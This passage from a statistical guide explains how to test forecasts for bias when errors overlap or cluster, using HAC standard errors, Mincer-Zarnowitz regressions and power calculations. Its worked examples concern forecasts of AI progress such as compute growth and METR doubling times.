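With $h=4$, the forecast made in period 1 has the error $n_2+n_3+n_4+n_5$ and the next one has $n_3+n_4+n_5+n_6$. They share three shocks out of four. In general, errors from forecasts made $k$ periods apart share $h-k$ shocks, and none once $k$ reaches $h$. If the shocks are independent with variance $K^2$, the covariance between two such errors is

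$$\gamma_k = (h-k)\,K^2 \ \text{ for } k<h, \qquad \gamma_k = 0 \ \text{ for } k\ge h.$$

The variance of each error is $\gamma_0 = hK^2$, so the autocorrelation at lag $k$ is $1-k/h$. For $h=4$ it is 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25 at the first three lags and then zero. For year-ahead forecasts made every month, successive errors have a correlation of 0.92.

This correlation is not a sign of bad forecasting. Someone making a year-ahead forecast in February cannot learn from the error in January's forecast, because nobody will know that error until the following January. *Risk Premia, Market Efficiency and the Exchange Rate* (1986), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, gives this explanation for exchange-rate forecasts up to 90 days ahead, sampled weekly. The forecaster does know the errors from forecasts made at least $h$ periods earlier, so if those errors help predict the new one, the forecaster has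 not made full use of them.

The errors of overlapping forecasts are most strongly correlated when shocks are permanent. If the series follows a known fixed trend with independent deviations, the forecast error is the deviation in the outcome period, so overlapping forecasts have independent errors. When half of each deviation carries over to the next period ($\rho=0.5$), the errors are correlated up to lag $h-1$, but more weakly than with permanent shocks.

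### What overlap does to the standard error

The precision of an average of autocorrelated data depends on the long-run variance, which is the variance plus twice the sum of all the autocovariances. For the ideal forecaster it is

$$\Lambda = \gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\gamma_k = K^2\left[h + h(h-1)\right] = h^2K^2,$$

which is $h$ times the ordinary variance. The variance of the mean of $n$ errors is about $\Lambda/n$, or $\gamma_0/(n/h)$, so $n$ overlapping errors carry roughly the information of $n/h$ independent ones. Forecasting weekly instead of monthly does not help, because it multiplies $n$ and $h$ by the same factor.

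For an exact example, take $n=12$ forecasts, each $h=4$ periods ahead, with shocks of variance 1 and a known drift. The twelve errors contain fifteen different shocks. The first shock enters one error, the second two, the third three, and the next nine enter four each, before the count falls back to three, two and one. The variance of the sum of the errors is the sum of the squares of these counts:

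$$2\,(1+4+9) + 9\times 16 = 172.$$

The variance of the mean error is 172/144 = 1.19, so the true standard error is 1.09. The naive formula uses the variance of one error, which is 4, and gives $\sqrt{4/12} = 0.58$. A test that rejects when the mean error is more than 1.96 naive standard errors from zero therefore has a cut-off of only 1.04 true standard errors, and it rejects an unbiased forecaster 30% of the time instead of 5%.

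Estimating the variance from the same twelve errors understates the standard error a little more. Errors that share shocks lie close together, so their sample variance averages 3.06 instead of the true value of 4.

The problem is much worse at longer lead times. The forecaster in the first section forecast a year ahead every month and collected 25 errors, which carry about as much information as two and a half independent errors. The true standard error is 3.2 times the naive one, so a nominal 5% test rejects a true null hypothesis more than half the time.

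### Correcting the standard error

The simplest remedy is to keep only forecasts that do not overlap, such as those from periods 1, 5 and 9 in the twelve-error example. If the drift is known, their errors are independent, so the ordinary t-test is valid and their mean has a standard error of $\sqrt{4/3} = 1.15$, barely more than the 1.09 from using all twelve. For the 25 monthly forecasts, the mean of the three from months 1, 13 and 25 has a smaller standard error than the mean of all 25 (2.0 against 2.2 in units of $K$), because it gives every shock equal weight, while the full average gives little weight to shocks near the ends of the record.

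The drawback is the high cut-off for three errors, 4.30, so the mean error would have to be about 5, or two and a half times the size of a typical miss, to count as significant. The result also depends on where the tester starts. Periods 2, 6 and 10 are as valid a choice as 1, 5 and 9, but might give a different answer. Hedegaard and Hodrick, in *Estimating the Risk-Return Tradeoff with Overlapping Data Inference*, found considerable differences between estimates from non-overlapping samples of stock returns that began on different days. A tester who tries all four starting points and reports the most significant result no longer has a 5% test. Dividing the 5% among the four tests fixes this, but raises the cut-off for each from 4.30 to 8.86.

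Hansen and Hodrick (1980), in *Forward Exchange Rates as Optimal Predictors of Future Spot Rates*, kept all the overlapping data and corrected the standard error instead. For a mean, their method estimates the autocovariances from the errors,

$$\hat\gamma_k = \frac1n\sum_{t=1}^{n-k}(e_t-\bar e)(e_{t+k}-\bar e),$$

where $e_t$ is the error of the forecast made in period $t$, and adds them up to lag $h-1$:

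$$\hat\Lambda_{HH} = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k.$$

The standard error is $\sqrt{\hat\Lambda_{HH}/n}$. The method assumes that correlation stops at lag $h-1$, as it does for an ideal forecaster. With the true autocovariances, $\hat\Lambda_{HH}$ is $4+2(3+2+1) = 16$, the correct long-run variance.

The estimated long-run variance can be negative, which leaves no usable standard error. For the twelve errors 1, 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, 1, 2, 1, −1, −2, −1, the estimated autocovariances at lags 0 to 3 are 2, 1.08, −0.67 and −1.5. The long-run variance is the lag-0 value plus twice the sum of the others, or −0.17. Adding a constant bias to all twelve errors would not change this estimate, so we would have no standard error for testing that bias.

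Newey and West (1986), in *A Simple, Positive Semi-Definite, Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Consistent Covariance Matrix*, solved that problem with declining weights:

$$\hat\Lambda_{NW} = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{M-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{M}\right)\hat\gamma_k.$$

This can never be negative. It is the standard error most software reports as HAC, short for "heteroskedasticity and autocorrelation consistent". The number of lags is up to the user, and for overlapping forecasts $h-1$ is a natural choice. But the weights then shrink autocovariances that belong in the sum at full size. With $M=4$ in the example, and the true autocovariances,

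$$4 + 2\,(0.75\times3 + 0.5\times2 + 0.25\times1) = 11,$$

which is well short of 16. More data will not close the gap while the number of lags stays at $h-1$, and at long lead times the formula recovers only about two thirds of the true value. Using more lags reduces this shortfall, but the additional autocovariances are noisy.

Fixed-smoothing methods accept that the estimate is noisy and raise the cut-off to allow for it. Kiefer and Vogelsang's fixed-b version uses the Newey-West formula with $M$ equal to a fixed fraction $b$ of the sample. The 5% cut-off is then approximately

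$$1.96 + 2.97\,b + 0.42\,b^2 - 0.53\,b^3,$$

which is 2.26 for $b=0.1$ and 3.48 for $b=0.5$. Lazarus, Lewis and colleagues (2018), in *HAR Inference*, recommend $M = 1.3\sqrt n$, rounded up. For 200 observations that is 19, where the usual textbook rule gives 5.

They also recommend a variant that needs only ordinary t tables. It measures how strongly the errors follow each of $B$ slow cosine waves across the record and averages the squares:

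$$\hat\Lambda_{cos} = \frac1B\sum_{j=1}^{B}\left(\sqrt{\frac2n}\sum_{t=1}^n e_t\cos\left[\frac{\pi j\,(t-1/2)}{n}\right]\right)^2,$$

with $B = 0.4\,n^{2/3}$, rounded down. The cut-off comes from the t distribution with $B$ degrees of freedom.

Both versions assume that the errors are stationary and not too persistent. Lazarus and colleagues designed their rules for series no more persistent than one that carries over 70% of each deviation from its mean into the next period. By the measures of persistence in their formulas, overlapping errors reach that limit when forecasts are made eight to ten periods ahead. Year-ahead forecasts are within the limit if made quarterly (four periods ahead) but exceed it if made monthly (twelve periods ahead).

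In the twelve-error example, one can calculate the average estimate each method would give when everything is estimated from the data. The true long-run variance for the table is 172/12 = 14.3, slightly below 16 because the first and last few shocks enter fewer errors.

| Method | Average estimate of the long-run variance | Standard error it implies | 5% cut-off | Mean error needed to reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
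| True value, if known | 14.3 | 1.09 | 1.96 | 2.1 |
| Naive t-test | 3.1 | 0.51 | 2.20 | 1.1 |
| Hansen-Hodrick | 6.8 | 0.75 | 1.96 | 1.5 |
| Newey-West, 3 lags | 5.7 | 0.69 | 1.96 | 1.3 |
| Fixed-b, $M=5$ | 5.6 | 0.68 | 3.23 | 2.2 |
| Cosine, $B=2$ | 10.3 | 0.93 | 4.30 | 4.0 |
| Three non-overlapping errors | 16.0 | 1.15 | 4.30 | 5.0 |

The Hansen-Hodrick and Newey-West estimates are less than half of the true long-run variance, mainly because the autocovariances are computed after subtracting the sample mean, which in a short record removes much of the slow movement that the errors share. The fixed-b estimate is equally poor, but its higher cut-off compensates. The cosine method and the non-overlapping errors require a much larger mean error for significance. Each estimates a variance with two degrees of freedom, and such an estimate is often far too small, so their cut-offs must be high.

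Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold proposed a correction that keeps the Hansen-Hodrick estimate and multiplies the t-statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n+1-2h+h(h-1)/n}{n}}.$$

In the example, the factor is $\sqrt{0.5}$, which is equivalent to doubling the estimated long-run variance to 13.5, close to the true 14.3. The variance estimate can still be negative.

If the series is a random walk with drift and its value is available in every period, the tester can avoid the overlap by testing one-period errors. A wrong drift biases four-period forecasts by four times as much as one-period forecasts, so four times the average one-period error estimates the four-period bias. The fifteen one-period errors in the example are independent, so this estimate has a standard error of $4/\sqrt{15} = 1.03$, slightly smaller than 1.09, and the cut-off is only 2.14. The test fails if the bias appears only at long lead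 times, for example because growth has momentum.

Generalised least squares, which reweights the data using the known pattern of correlation, is a more general version of the same idea. According to *Overlapping data and hedge funds*, it has more power than Newey-West under standard assumptions, and Newey-West tests on overlapping data have the wrong size even with a thousand observations. But generalised least squares can give biased estimates in regressions on variables that respond to past shocks, which is why Hansen and Hodrick did not use it.

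Overlap can also worsen bias in regressions that test, for example, whether investment in AI predicts how far trend forecasts will miss. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson (2020) studied the equivalent regressions for stock returns in *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions*. The estimated effect in those regressions is biased in small samples because shocks to returns also move the predictor. The bias was up to 20% larger with overlapping data than with non-overlapping data, and the gain in precision from overlap nearly vanished when the predictor was very persistent.

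### How often the corrected tests reject

In *ForeComp* (2026), Shin and Schor simulated these methods on records of 25 to 1,000 observations, with 5,000 runs per setting. They tested whether two forecasters are equally accurate (the Diebold-Mariano test, covered in a later section), which requires the same kind of standard error. The table shows how often each method rejected a true hypothesis at the nominal 5% level, averaged over four settings in which the correlation does stop at lag $h-1$.

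| Method | $n=25$, $h=3$ | $n=25$, $h=12$ | $n=75$, $h=3$ | $n=75$, $h=12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hansen-Hodrick | 12% | 34% | 7% | 16% |
| Hansen-Hodrick, corrected | 7% | 12% | 5% | 10% |
| Newey-West, normal cut-offs | 14% | 18% | 10% | 12% |
| Fixed-b | 6% | 7% | 5% | 5% |
| Cosine | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |

The larger cut-off is essential to fixed-b. When Shin and Schor used the same large $M$ with normal cut-offs, the test rejected 19% of the time for $n=25$ and $h=12$, slightly more often than ordinary Newey-West.

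The results in the last two rows are better than they would be for forecasts of a random walk. The simulated shocks lose half their weight each period, so at $h=12$ the long-run variance is only about three times the ordinary variance, compared with twelve times for ideal year-ahead forecasts of a random walk made monthly. For 25 such random-walk forecasts, the cosine estimate would average only about two fifths of the true long-run variance, so the test would reject too often.

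The choice of cut-off can change the conclusion. Shin and Schor compared professional forecasts of current-quarter US output growth with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. With $M=9$, the Newey-West statistic was 2.26, which exceeds the normal cut-off of 1.96 but not the fixed-b cut-off of 2.64. The result was significant under the fixed-b test only when $M$ was 3 or less.

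All these estimators can also make the standard error too large. Casini (2021) points out in *Theory of Evolutionary Spectra for Heteroskedasticity and Autocorrelation Robust Inference* that when the mean of a series changes, the estimators treat the change as persistence. Every estimated autocovariance is then too high, and this bias is largest for methods that use many lags. Suppose that in the twelve-error example progress speeds up halfway, and the last six errors are each 3 higher than they would have been. The mean error rises by 1.5, but the average fixed-b estimate of the long-run variance rises from 5.6 to 12.3, and the mean error needed to reject rises from 2.2 to 3.3. As the jump grows, the t-statistic approaches 2.0, below the cut-off of 3.23, so the test fails to detect even a very large change. Forecasters of AI progress should therefore plot the errors over time before averaging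 them, and use a test for a change in growth if the errors shift.

### Dependence that the formulas miss

Now suppose the forecaster does not know the true drift, but estimates it once from $m=8$ earlier changes and uses that estimate for all twelve forecasts. The error in the estimated drift adds the same amount to each forecast error, with variance $h^2K^2/m = 16/8 = 2$. Averaging does not reduce this variance, so the variance of the mean is 1.19 + 2 = 3.19 and the true standard error is 1.79 instead of 1.09. HAC methods leave out this shared component because they subtract the mean first. Even a tester who knew the 1.09 exactly would reject an unbiased method 23% of the time. The same problem arises when someone checks a published growth rate, such as METR's seven-month doubling time, against one new model after another.

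If the drift is re-estimated every period from the latest eight changes, a positive shock raises the errors of forecasts already made but lowers the errors of later forecasts, because it raises the estimated drift. Over a long record these effects cancel almost completely. In the example, the standard error of the mean is 0.95, slightly below the value for a known drift. But the errors are now correlated well beyond lag $h-1$, which violates the assumption behind Hansen-Hodrick.

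Another source of dependence is several forecasts resolving at once. A single model release can settle forecasts of the longest time horizon, the ECI and half a dozen benchmark scores, and if the model is surprisingly good, all of them will probably be too low. If $q$ errors from one release have a common variance and a correlation $r$ with each other, together they are worth

$$\frac{q}{1+(q-1)\,r}$$

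independent errors. With eight questions and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8. Five releases with eight questions each give 40 errors but the information of only about nine, even if the releases are independent of each other. A test that treats all 40 as independent rejects a true hypothesis about 36% of the time. Adding questions has little effect, because with a correlation of 0.5 even an unlimited number per release is worth only two independent errors.

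Models also come out at irregular dates, which breaks the link between lags and shared shocks. Suppose someone makes year-ahead forecasts in January, February and September. The January and February forecasts share eleven months, while the February and September ones share five, but a HAC formula treats both pairs as neighbours. If shocks build up evenly over time, the covariance of two errors is $K^2$ times the length of time that their spans share, $o_{ij}$, so

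$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{K^2}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\sum_{j=1}^n o_{ij},$$

where $o_{ii}$ is the forecast's own lead time. For these three forecasts the sum is 3 × 12 + 2 × (11 + 4 + 5) = 76, and the variance of the mean is $8.4K^2$, compared with $4K^2$ for three independent errors. The formula also handles forecasts with different lead times. It needs an estimate of $K$, which can come from the changes in the series as in the previous section, and it relies on the random walk being a good description.

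### Clustering by date

When errors come in groups, the tester can average the errors in each group and run an ordinary t-test on the group averages. With $G$ groups, the cut-off comes from the t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom. This allows any amount of correlation within a group, without the need to estimate it. It works well when the same release resolves many questions, provided the groups are independent of each other.

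Grouping forecast errors by release or resolution date is not enough when lead times are long. Year-ahead forecasts resolved in June and in September share nine months of shocks, so their groups are correlated. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (Krüger and Plett, 2024) describes the same pattern for forecasts of annual economic growth. In its model, errors for different target years are independent if all forecasts are made at most a year ahead, but errors for neighbouring years are correlated if some forecasts are made up to two years ahead.

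The groups must therefore cover blocks of time that are long compared with the lead time, so there can be only a few. Shin and Schor simulated 25 observations with $h=12$, using a design in which correlation can extend beyond lag $h-1$. The rejection rate was 5% with two blocks, 7% with five and 13% with ten. But a test with two blocks has almost no power, because the cut-off for a t-statistic with one degree of freedom is 12.7.

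Standard software often uses a formula for clustered standard errors that assumes many groups, and takes its cut-offs from the normal distribution. With equal-sized, independent groups, a 5% test done this way rejects a true hypothesis 25% of the time with three groups, 15% with five and 6% with 32. Unequal groups make this worse, which matters for AI because some releases settle many more questions than others. Krüger and Plett had 1,307 errors for German growth forecasts but only 32 target years, and about 42 target years for the United States. They doubted that theory for large numbers of groups applied, so they ran simulations modelled on their data instead.

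### Choosing a standard error

The table below lists valid standard errors for common situations. The minimum sample is the approximate size at which the test has an 80% chance of detecting a bias as large as the standard deviation of one error (or, for clustered data, of one group average). Year-ahead forecasts therefore need a record of roughly a decade, however often people make them. Smaller samples can reliably detect only larger biases. With three independent errors, the bias must be at least about three standard deviations.

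| Situation | Valid standard error | Minimum sample |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts one period ahead | $s/\sqrt n$, t cut-off with $n-1$ degrees of freedom | 10 errors |
| Overlapping forecasts, long record | Cosine or fixed-b, with their own cut-offs | $10h$ to $12h$ errors |
| Overlapping forecasts, short record | $s/\sqrt n$ on non-overlapping errors, from a starting point chosen in advance | 10 non-overlapping errors |
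| Random walk observed every period | $s/\sqrt n$ on one-period errors | About $8h$ periods |
| Drift estimated once, from $m$ periods | Add $h^2K^2/m$ to the variance of the mean | $m$ of at least $8h$, plus a long record of errors |
| Several questions per release, no overlap between releases | t-test on the average error for each release | 10 releases |
| Irregular dates or mixed lead times | Shared-time formula, with $K$ from past changes | Equivalent of 10 non-overlapping errors |
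| Several of these problems at once | Simulated null distribution, from rerunning the forecasts on artificial data | Depends on the simulation |

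## Testing forecasts for bias

The most direct test for bias regresses the forecast errors at a given lead time on a constant,

$$e_{t+h|t} = \delta_h + \nu_{t+h},$$

where $\nu_{t+h}$ is random noise, and tests whether $\delta_h$ is zero. The estimate of $\delta_h$ is simply the average error at lead time $h$, and the tester divides it by a standard error that allows for overlap. Holden and Peel (1990), in *On Testing for Unbiasedness and Efficiency of Forecasts*, showed that an older and more popular test demands more than unbiasedness.

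Large errors in opposite directions can average to nearly zero. In *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, Seong and Lee (2025) ran the mean-error test on 25 to 45 forecasts at each of five lead times. Average errors ranged from −0.30 to +0.13 percentage points, and none was significant at the 5% level. But the forecasts leaned towards the bank's inflation target, tending to be too high when inflation was below it and too low when inflation was above it. When the test used a separate average for each situation, it rejected unbiasedness for forecasts one and three quarters ahead.

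A forecaster of AI progress who always predicts the long-run rate could show the same pattern, with positive errors in fast periods and negative ones in slow periods. Anyone who splits the errors this way should define the groups by something known at the forecast date, because grouping them by how fast progress turned out to be will produce positive errors in one group and negative ones in the other even for a perfect method.

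### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

The older test comes from Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. It regresses the outcome on the forecast,

$$y_{t+h} = \alpha + \beta\,\hat y_{t+h|t} + u_{t+h},$$

and tests $\alpha=0$ and $\beta=1$ jointly. A slope below 1 means that unusually high forecasts tend to be too high and unusually low ones too low. The regression also splits the mean squared error into three parts:

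$$\text{MSE} = \bar e^{\,2} + (1-\beta)^2\,\text{Var}(\hat y) + (1-r^2)\,\text{Var}(y),$$

where $r^2$ is the regression's R². The terms come from bias, a wrong slope, and scatter that no straight-line correction could remove. One set of forecasts of US consumer spending for 1953 to 1963 was too low by $8.8 billion a year on average. Bias accounted for 76% of its mean squared error, the slope for 12% and scatter for the remaining 12%.

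The joint hypothesis is sufficient for unbiasedness but not necessary, as Holden and Peel pointed out, because a line with the wrong slope can still pass through the point where the average forecast equals the average outcome. Seong and Lee's four-quarter inflation forecasts are an example. Their average error was only +0.13, with a standard error of 0.42, but the joint test rejected strongly. The slope was 0.42, so when a forecast was one point higher than usual, inflation was on average only 0.42 points higher.

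The regression is unreliable when the outcome and the forecast both have unit roots. In the simplest case, a random walk without drift, the best forecast is the latest value, so the test regresses the series on its own past, as the Dickey-Fuller test does. With 100 observations, the estimated slope averages about 0.95 instead of the true value of 1, and the t- and F-statistics do not follow their usual distributions. Webb (1987), in *The Irrelevance of Tests for Bias in Series of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, simulated 1,000 such series of 100 observations each and tested the best possible forecasts. The test wrongly found bias at the 5% level in 189 of the series.

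Strong drift reduces these false alarms, because steady growth is much larger than the random wandering in the series, but it also makes the slope and R² almost meaningless. Suppose a series grows by about two doublings a year and a forecaster always predicts that the latest value will double over the next year. The slope and R² will both be close to 1, and only the intercept will show that the forecaster misses half the growth.

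The remedy is to subtract the value at the forecast date from both sides:

$$y_{t+h} - y_t = \alpha + \beta\,(\hat y_{t+h|t} - y_t) + u_{t+h}.$$

Subtracting $y_t$ from both the forecast and the outcome leaves the forecast errors unchanged, but the regression then compares predicted growth with actual growth. In Mincer and Zarnowitz's data, the slopes for three sets of forecasts of US national output were between 0.93 and 0.96 in levels, with R² of at least 0.97. When the regressions used changes instead, the slopes fell to between 0.68 and 0.77 and R² fell to between 0.41 and 0.81.

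The levels and changes versions of the test can lead to opposite conclusions. *Cointegration and Forward and Spot Exchange Rate Regressions* (Zivot, 1997) reviewed tests of whether the forward exchange rate, a price agreed today for currency delivered later, is an unbiased forecast of the future rate. Regressions in levels usually gave slopes very close to 1 and supported unbiasedness. Regressions in changes overwhelmingly rejected it, and their slopes were typically negative.

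The regression in changes assumes that the forecast and the series move together one for one in the long run, so that the gap between them is stationary. In simulations, Maynard (2003), *Testing for Forward-Rate Unbiasedness*, found that even very small departures from this assumption can bias the slope substantially. A noisy starting value also causes trouble because it enters both sides of the regression, and the newest AI time horizons are very noisy.

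Even when the regression uses changes, the slope is not very informative about a pure trend forecast. If the forecaster always assumes the same growth rate, every predicted change at a given lead time is identical, and the regression cannot estimate a slope. If the forecaster re-estimates the drift of a random walk from the latest $m$ changes, the predictions vary only because of past shocks, which are unrelated to future ones. The true slope is then 0, and with enough data the test will reject an unbiased method with the right model. The mean-error test is more useful for these forecasts. The slope is informative when predicted growth varies with relevant information, as it may for expert forecasts that respond to news about chips or spending.

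### Why errors at different lead times cannot simply be averaged

A forecast that starts from the latest value and assumes the wrong growth rate gets worse in proportion to the lead time. If true growth is $b$ and the assumed growth is $\tilde b$, the bias is

$$\delta_h = h\,(b-\tilde b).$$

If a forecaster underestimates growth by 0.2 doublings a year, the forecasts are too low by 0.1 doublings at six months, 0.4 at two years and 1.0 at five years. The average bias therefore depends on the mix of horizons. It is 0.24 doublings for eight six-month forecasts and two four-year forecasts, but 0.66 for two six-month forecasts and eight four-year forecasts, even though the growth error is the same.

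Testing each lead time separately avoids this but leaves few errors in each test. To pool errors across lead times, a tester can divide each one by its predicted standard error, $\hat K\sqrt{h+h^2/m}$. Farmer and Lafond used this scaled error, here called $z$, to combine errors across technologies. Under the random-walk model, $z$ has mean zero and variance $(m-1)/(m-3)$ at every lead time, which is 2 with $m=5$ past changes and 1.4 with $m=8$.

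Suppose a forecaster has estimated the drift and $\hat K = 0.41$ from eight yearly changes, as in the earlier example, and misses by +0.5 doublings at one year, +1.2 at three years and +1.9 at five years. The predicted standard errors are 0.44, 0.84 and 1.18, so the scaled errors are 1.14, 1.43 and 1.61, which average 1.39. If the three were independent and $K$ were known, this average would be 2.4 standard errors from zero. But if the forecaster made all three forecasts on the same date, the scaled errors are not independent, because the first year's shock and the mistake in the drift enter all of them. Allowing for this, the average is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. Seong and Lee kept their lead times separate because errors in forecasts of the same outcome tend to move together.

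The rule assumes a random walk with drift, independent shocks of constant size, and a drift estimated from the latest $m$ changes. If the series follows a fixed trend instead, errors grow much more slowly than the formula implies, so the rule shrinks the long-range errors too much and the test may miss a bias in them. If shocks tend to be followed by others in the same direction, the rule shrinks those errors too little and the test finds bias too often.

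The average $z$ also doesn't estimate the bias in a useful unit. If the growth rate was fixed in advance and the forecasts do not overlap, the best estimate of the error in that rate is the sum of the forecast errors divided by the sum of the lead times. This equals the average actual growth rate over the years covered minus the assumed rate.

The sign test, described in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination* (Diebold and Lopez, 1995), needs fewer assumptions. If the errors are independent and each is equally likely to be positive or negative, the number of positive errors has the same distribution as the number of heads in fair coin tosses. The test uses only the sign of each error, so errors from different lead times can be pooled without scaling. In a two-sided test, six positive errors out of six are significant at the 5% level (p = 0.031), but five out of five are not.

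A count of underestimates can still mislead if the forecast errors aren't independent. Mincer and Zarnowitz counted 64 forecasts from eight sources for years when US output rose, and 43 of them underestimated the increase. They put the probability of so many underestimates at 0.4%. But the forecasts covered at most eleven different years, so a few surprisingly strong years could have produced most of the 43.

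### How many years a test needs

Under a random walk with drift, the estimated growth rate becomes more precise only with a longer record, however often models are released. The standard error of the estimate is $K/\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the number of years and $K$ is the size of a typical yearly shock. With $K=0.41$, four years of yearly data give a standard error of 0.41/2 = 0.205 doublings a year. Monthly data over the same period would contain 48 changes, with typical shocks of 0.41/√12 = 0.118. The standard error of monthly growth would be 0.118/√48 = 0.017 doublings a month, which is again 0.205 a year.

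For a two-sided 5% test to have 80% power, the true mistake in the growth rate, $\delta$, must be about 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Solving $\delta = 2.80\,K/\sqrt D$ gives

$$D = \left(\frac{2.80\,K}{\delta}\right)^2 .$$

With $K=0.41$ and $\delta=0.2$, the requirement is 33 years. If the tester has to estimate $K$ from yearly data, the t distribution adds a year or two, raising the requirement to about 34 years. AI forecasters have far fewer years of data. The table shows how quickly the requirement falls for larger mistakes and rises for more volatile series.

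| Difference in growth, in doublings a year | Example | Years needed, $K=0.41$ | Years needed, $K=0.82$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | Doubling every 6 months or every 6.7 months | 33 | 132 |
| 0.32 | Fivefold or fourfold growth a year | 13 | 51 |
| 0.50 | Doubling every 6 months or every 8 months | 5.3 | 21 |
| 0.92 | Doubling every 131 days or every 196 days | 1.5 | 6.2 |

The second row uses Epoch AI's central estimate of growth in training compute and the lower end of its interval. The last row uses METR's doubling times since 2023 and since 2019. A tester could distinguish METR's two rates fairly soon, but only if they chose the rates before seeing the data.

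If the trend were fixed, with deviations of 0.233 doublings around the line as in the earlier example, seven yearly values would be enough to detect a slope error of 0.2 with 80% power. Extra models in each year would also help, as long as their deviations were independent. Allowing for permanent shocks raises the requirement to 34 years.

These figures are for testing a specific growth rate, such as a published doubling time taken at face value. A test of whether growth has changed since the forecaster estimated it must also account for the uncertainty in that estimate, so the variance becomes $K^2(1/D_0 + 1/D)$, where $D_0$ is the length of the original record. With $D_0=8$ and $K=0.41$, the test could not detect a difference smaller than 2.80 × 0.41/√8 = 0.41 doublings a year with 80% power, however long the later record.

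Someone who only wants better forecasts does not need to wait for statistical significance. Adding the estimated bias to future forecasts lowers their expected squared error once $K^2/D$ is smaller than $\delta^2$. For a mistake of 0.2, that takes (0.41/0.2)² = 4.2 years. If the mistake is smaller or there is none, correcting after four years would make the forecasts worse on average, and the forecaster does not know how large the mistake is.

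Correcting forecasts for bias has had mixed results. Webb found bias in an economic consultancy's inflation forecasts and corrected each forecast using only earlier errors, but the corrected forecasts were slightly less accurate than the originals. Seong and Lee's correction, based on the correlation between successive errors, consistently reduced the typical error. Croushore (2025), in *Can You Improve Upon the GDP Forecasts of Professional Forecasters*, examined forecast errors that changes in monetary policy seemed to predict and found it difficult to use this pattern to improve forecasts in real time.

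### What a non-zero average error can mean

A positive average error can come from a forecast growth rate that is always too low, or from a single surprise that many overlapping forecasts share. Suppose one unexpected doubling in month 18 is the only source of error in the 25 year-ahead forecasts from the earlier three-year example. Twelve of them then miss by one doubling, and the average error is 0.48. The naive t-statistic is 4.7, which looks like overwhelming evidence of bias. But 35 of the one-month errors are zero and one is +1, so their t-statistic is exactly 1. The one-month errors would have been positive from month 18 on if growth had sped up then, and from the start if the forecast growth rate had always been too low.

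Forecasters can also look biased because they allowed for a rare event that did not happen. Economists call this a peso problem, after a long period when markets priced in a devaluation of the Mexican peso while its official rate stayed fixed. Webb's example is Russian shares in 1916, whose prices would have looked too low to anyone who ignored the risk of revolution. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that training compute does not grow, when it would otherwise have doubled twice. The correct average forecast is then 0.2 doublings below the uninterrupted trend. In years without a stop, growth exceeds this forecast by 0.2 doublings on average, and there is a 43% chance of eight such years in a row. The mean-error test cannot distinguish this forecaster from one who has underestimated growth.

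Some forecasters are biased on purpose. Unbiasedness is the best policy for minimising squared error, and Patton and Timmermann note that almost all empirical tests assume this goal. It is not the best policy if an error in one direction costs more. Suppose each doubling by which the outcome exceeds the forecast costs $c_u$, and each doubling by which it falls short costs $c_o$. The cheapest forecast is the value that the outcome has a probability of

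$$\frac{c_u}{c_u+c_o}$$

of staying below. A safety planner who regards unexpectedly fast progress as three times as costly as unexpectedly slow progress should therefore forecast the 75th percentile. In the random-walk example, that is 0.6 doublings above the median for a forecast three years ahead, so the planner's average error is about −0.6 even with a perfect model. Seong and Lee cite evidence of such a preference at the US Federal Reserve, where overestimating inflation appeared to be less costly than underestimating it.

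Deliberate bias of this kind grows with the forecast's uncertainty rather than its lead time. Between one and three years ahead, the planner's bias nearly doubles, whereas the bias from a wrong growth rate triples. Few records are long enough to show the difference, so it is better to ask forecasters what they are trying to predict. If they state a 75th percentile, the tester can check whether about a quarter of outcomes are higher. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) adapts the Mincer-Zarnowitz test to such forecasts. It also adds variables known at the forecast date to the regression, whose coefficients should be zero if the forecaster has used them well. In its simulations, this version rejected optimal forecasts close to 5% of the time.

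The last explanation is a median forecast judged as a mean. When a forecaster extends a trend in logs and converts the result back to FLOP or minutes, the result is a median, with an equal chance of a higher or lower outcome. The average outcome is higher, because a doubling adds more than a halving takes away. If errors in natural logs are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$,

$$\text{mean} = \text{median}\times e^{\sigma^2/2}.$$

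For the three-year forecast in the example, the standard error of 0.84 doublings is 0.58 in natural logs, so the mean is 18% above the median. For a ten-year forecast, the mean is about two and a half times the median. Averaging errors in FLOP will therefore make a good median forecast look too low. Farmer and Lafond forecast medians partly because this does not require estimating the variance. Measuring errors in logs removes the problem if those errors are symmetric. If progress in logs has occasional large upward jumps, the median is below the mean there too, and the sign test is the right test for a median. This matters for AI because surveys and forecasting tournaments, whose record a later section covers, commonly publish medians.

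### Testing how forecasts change

We can learn about a forecaster before outcomes are known by checking whether their successive forecasts of the same outcome, such as the largest training run of 2030, change in predictable ways. Good revisions should be unpredictable, because forecasters who know they will probably raise their forecast next quarter should raise it now. *Forecasting Efficiency* (Nordhaus, 1987) turned this into a test of weak efficiency, which requires that revisions and errors both be uncorrelated with earlier revisions.

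For an outcome at date $T$, the regression for errors is

$$e_{T|t} = a_0 + a_1\,(\hat y_{T|t}-\hat y_{T|t-1}) + u_T,$$

and both coefficients should be zero. A positive $a_1$ means that the forecaster reacted too little, because upward revisions tend to precede outcomes that are higher still. A negative $a_1$ means that the forecaster reacted too much. Correlating each revision with the one before it works in the same way and does not need the outcome, so it can already be applied to forecasts for 2030.

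Trend methods can react too little or too much to new data. In the earlier example, a last value of 17.0 instead of 16.0 raised the fitted line's forecast for year 11 by 0.58 doublings and the random-walk forecast by 1.38. If the series is a random walk, someone who knew the true drift would have raised the forecast by exactly one doubling. The fitted line's forecast rose 0.42 too little, which will show up as further upward revisions or a positive error. The random-walk forecast rose 0.38 too much, because the higher last value also increased the estimated growth rate.

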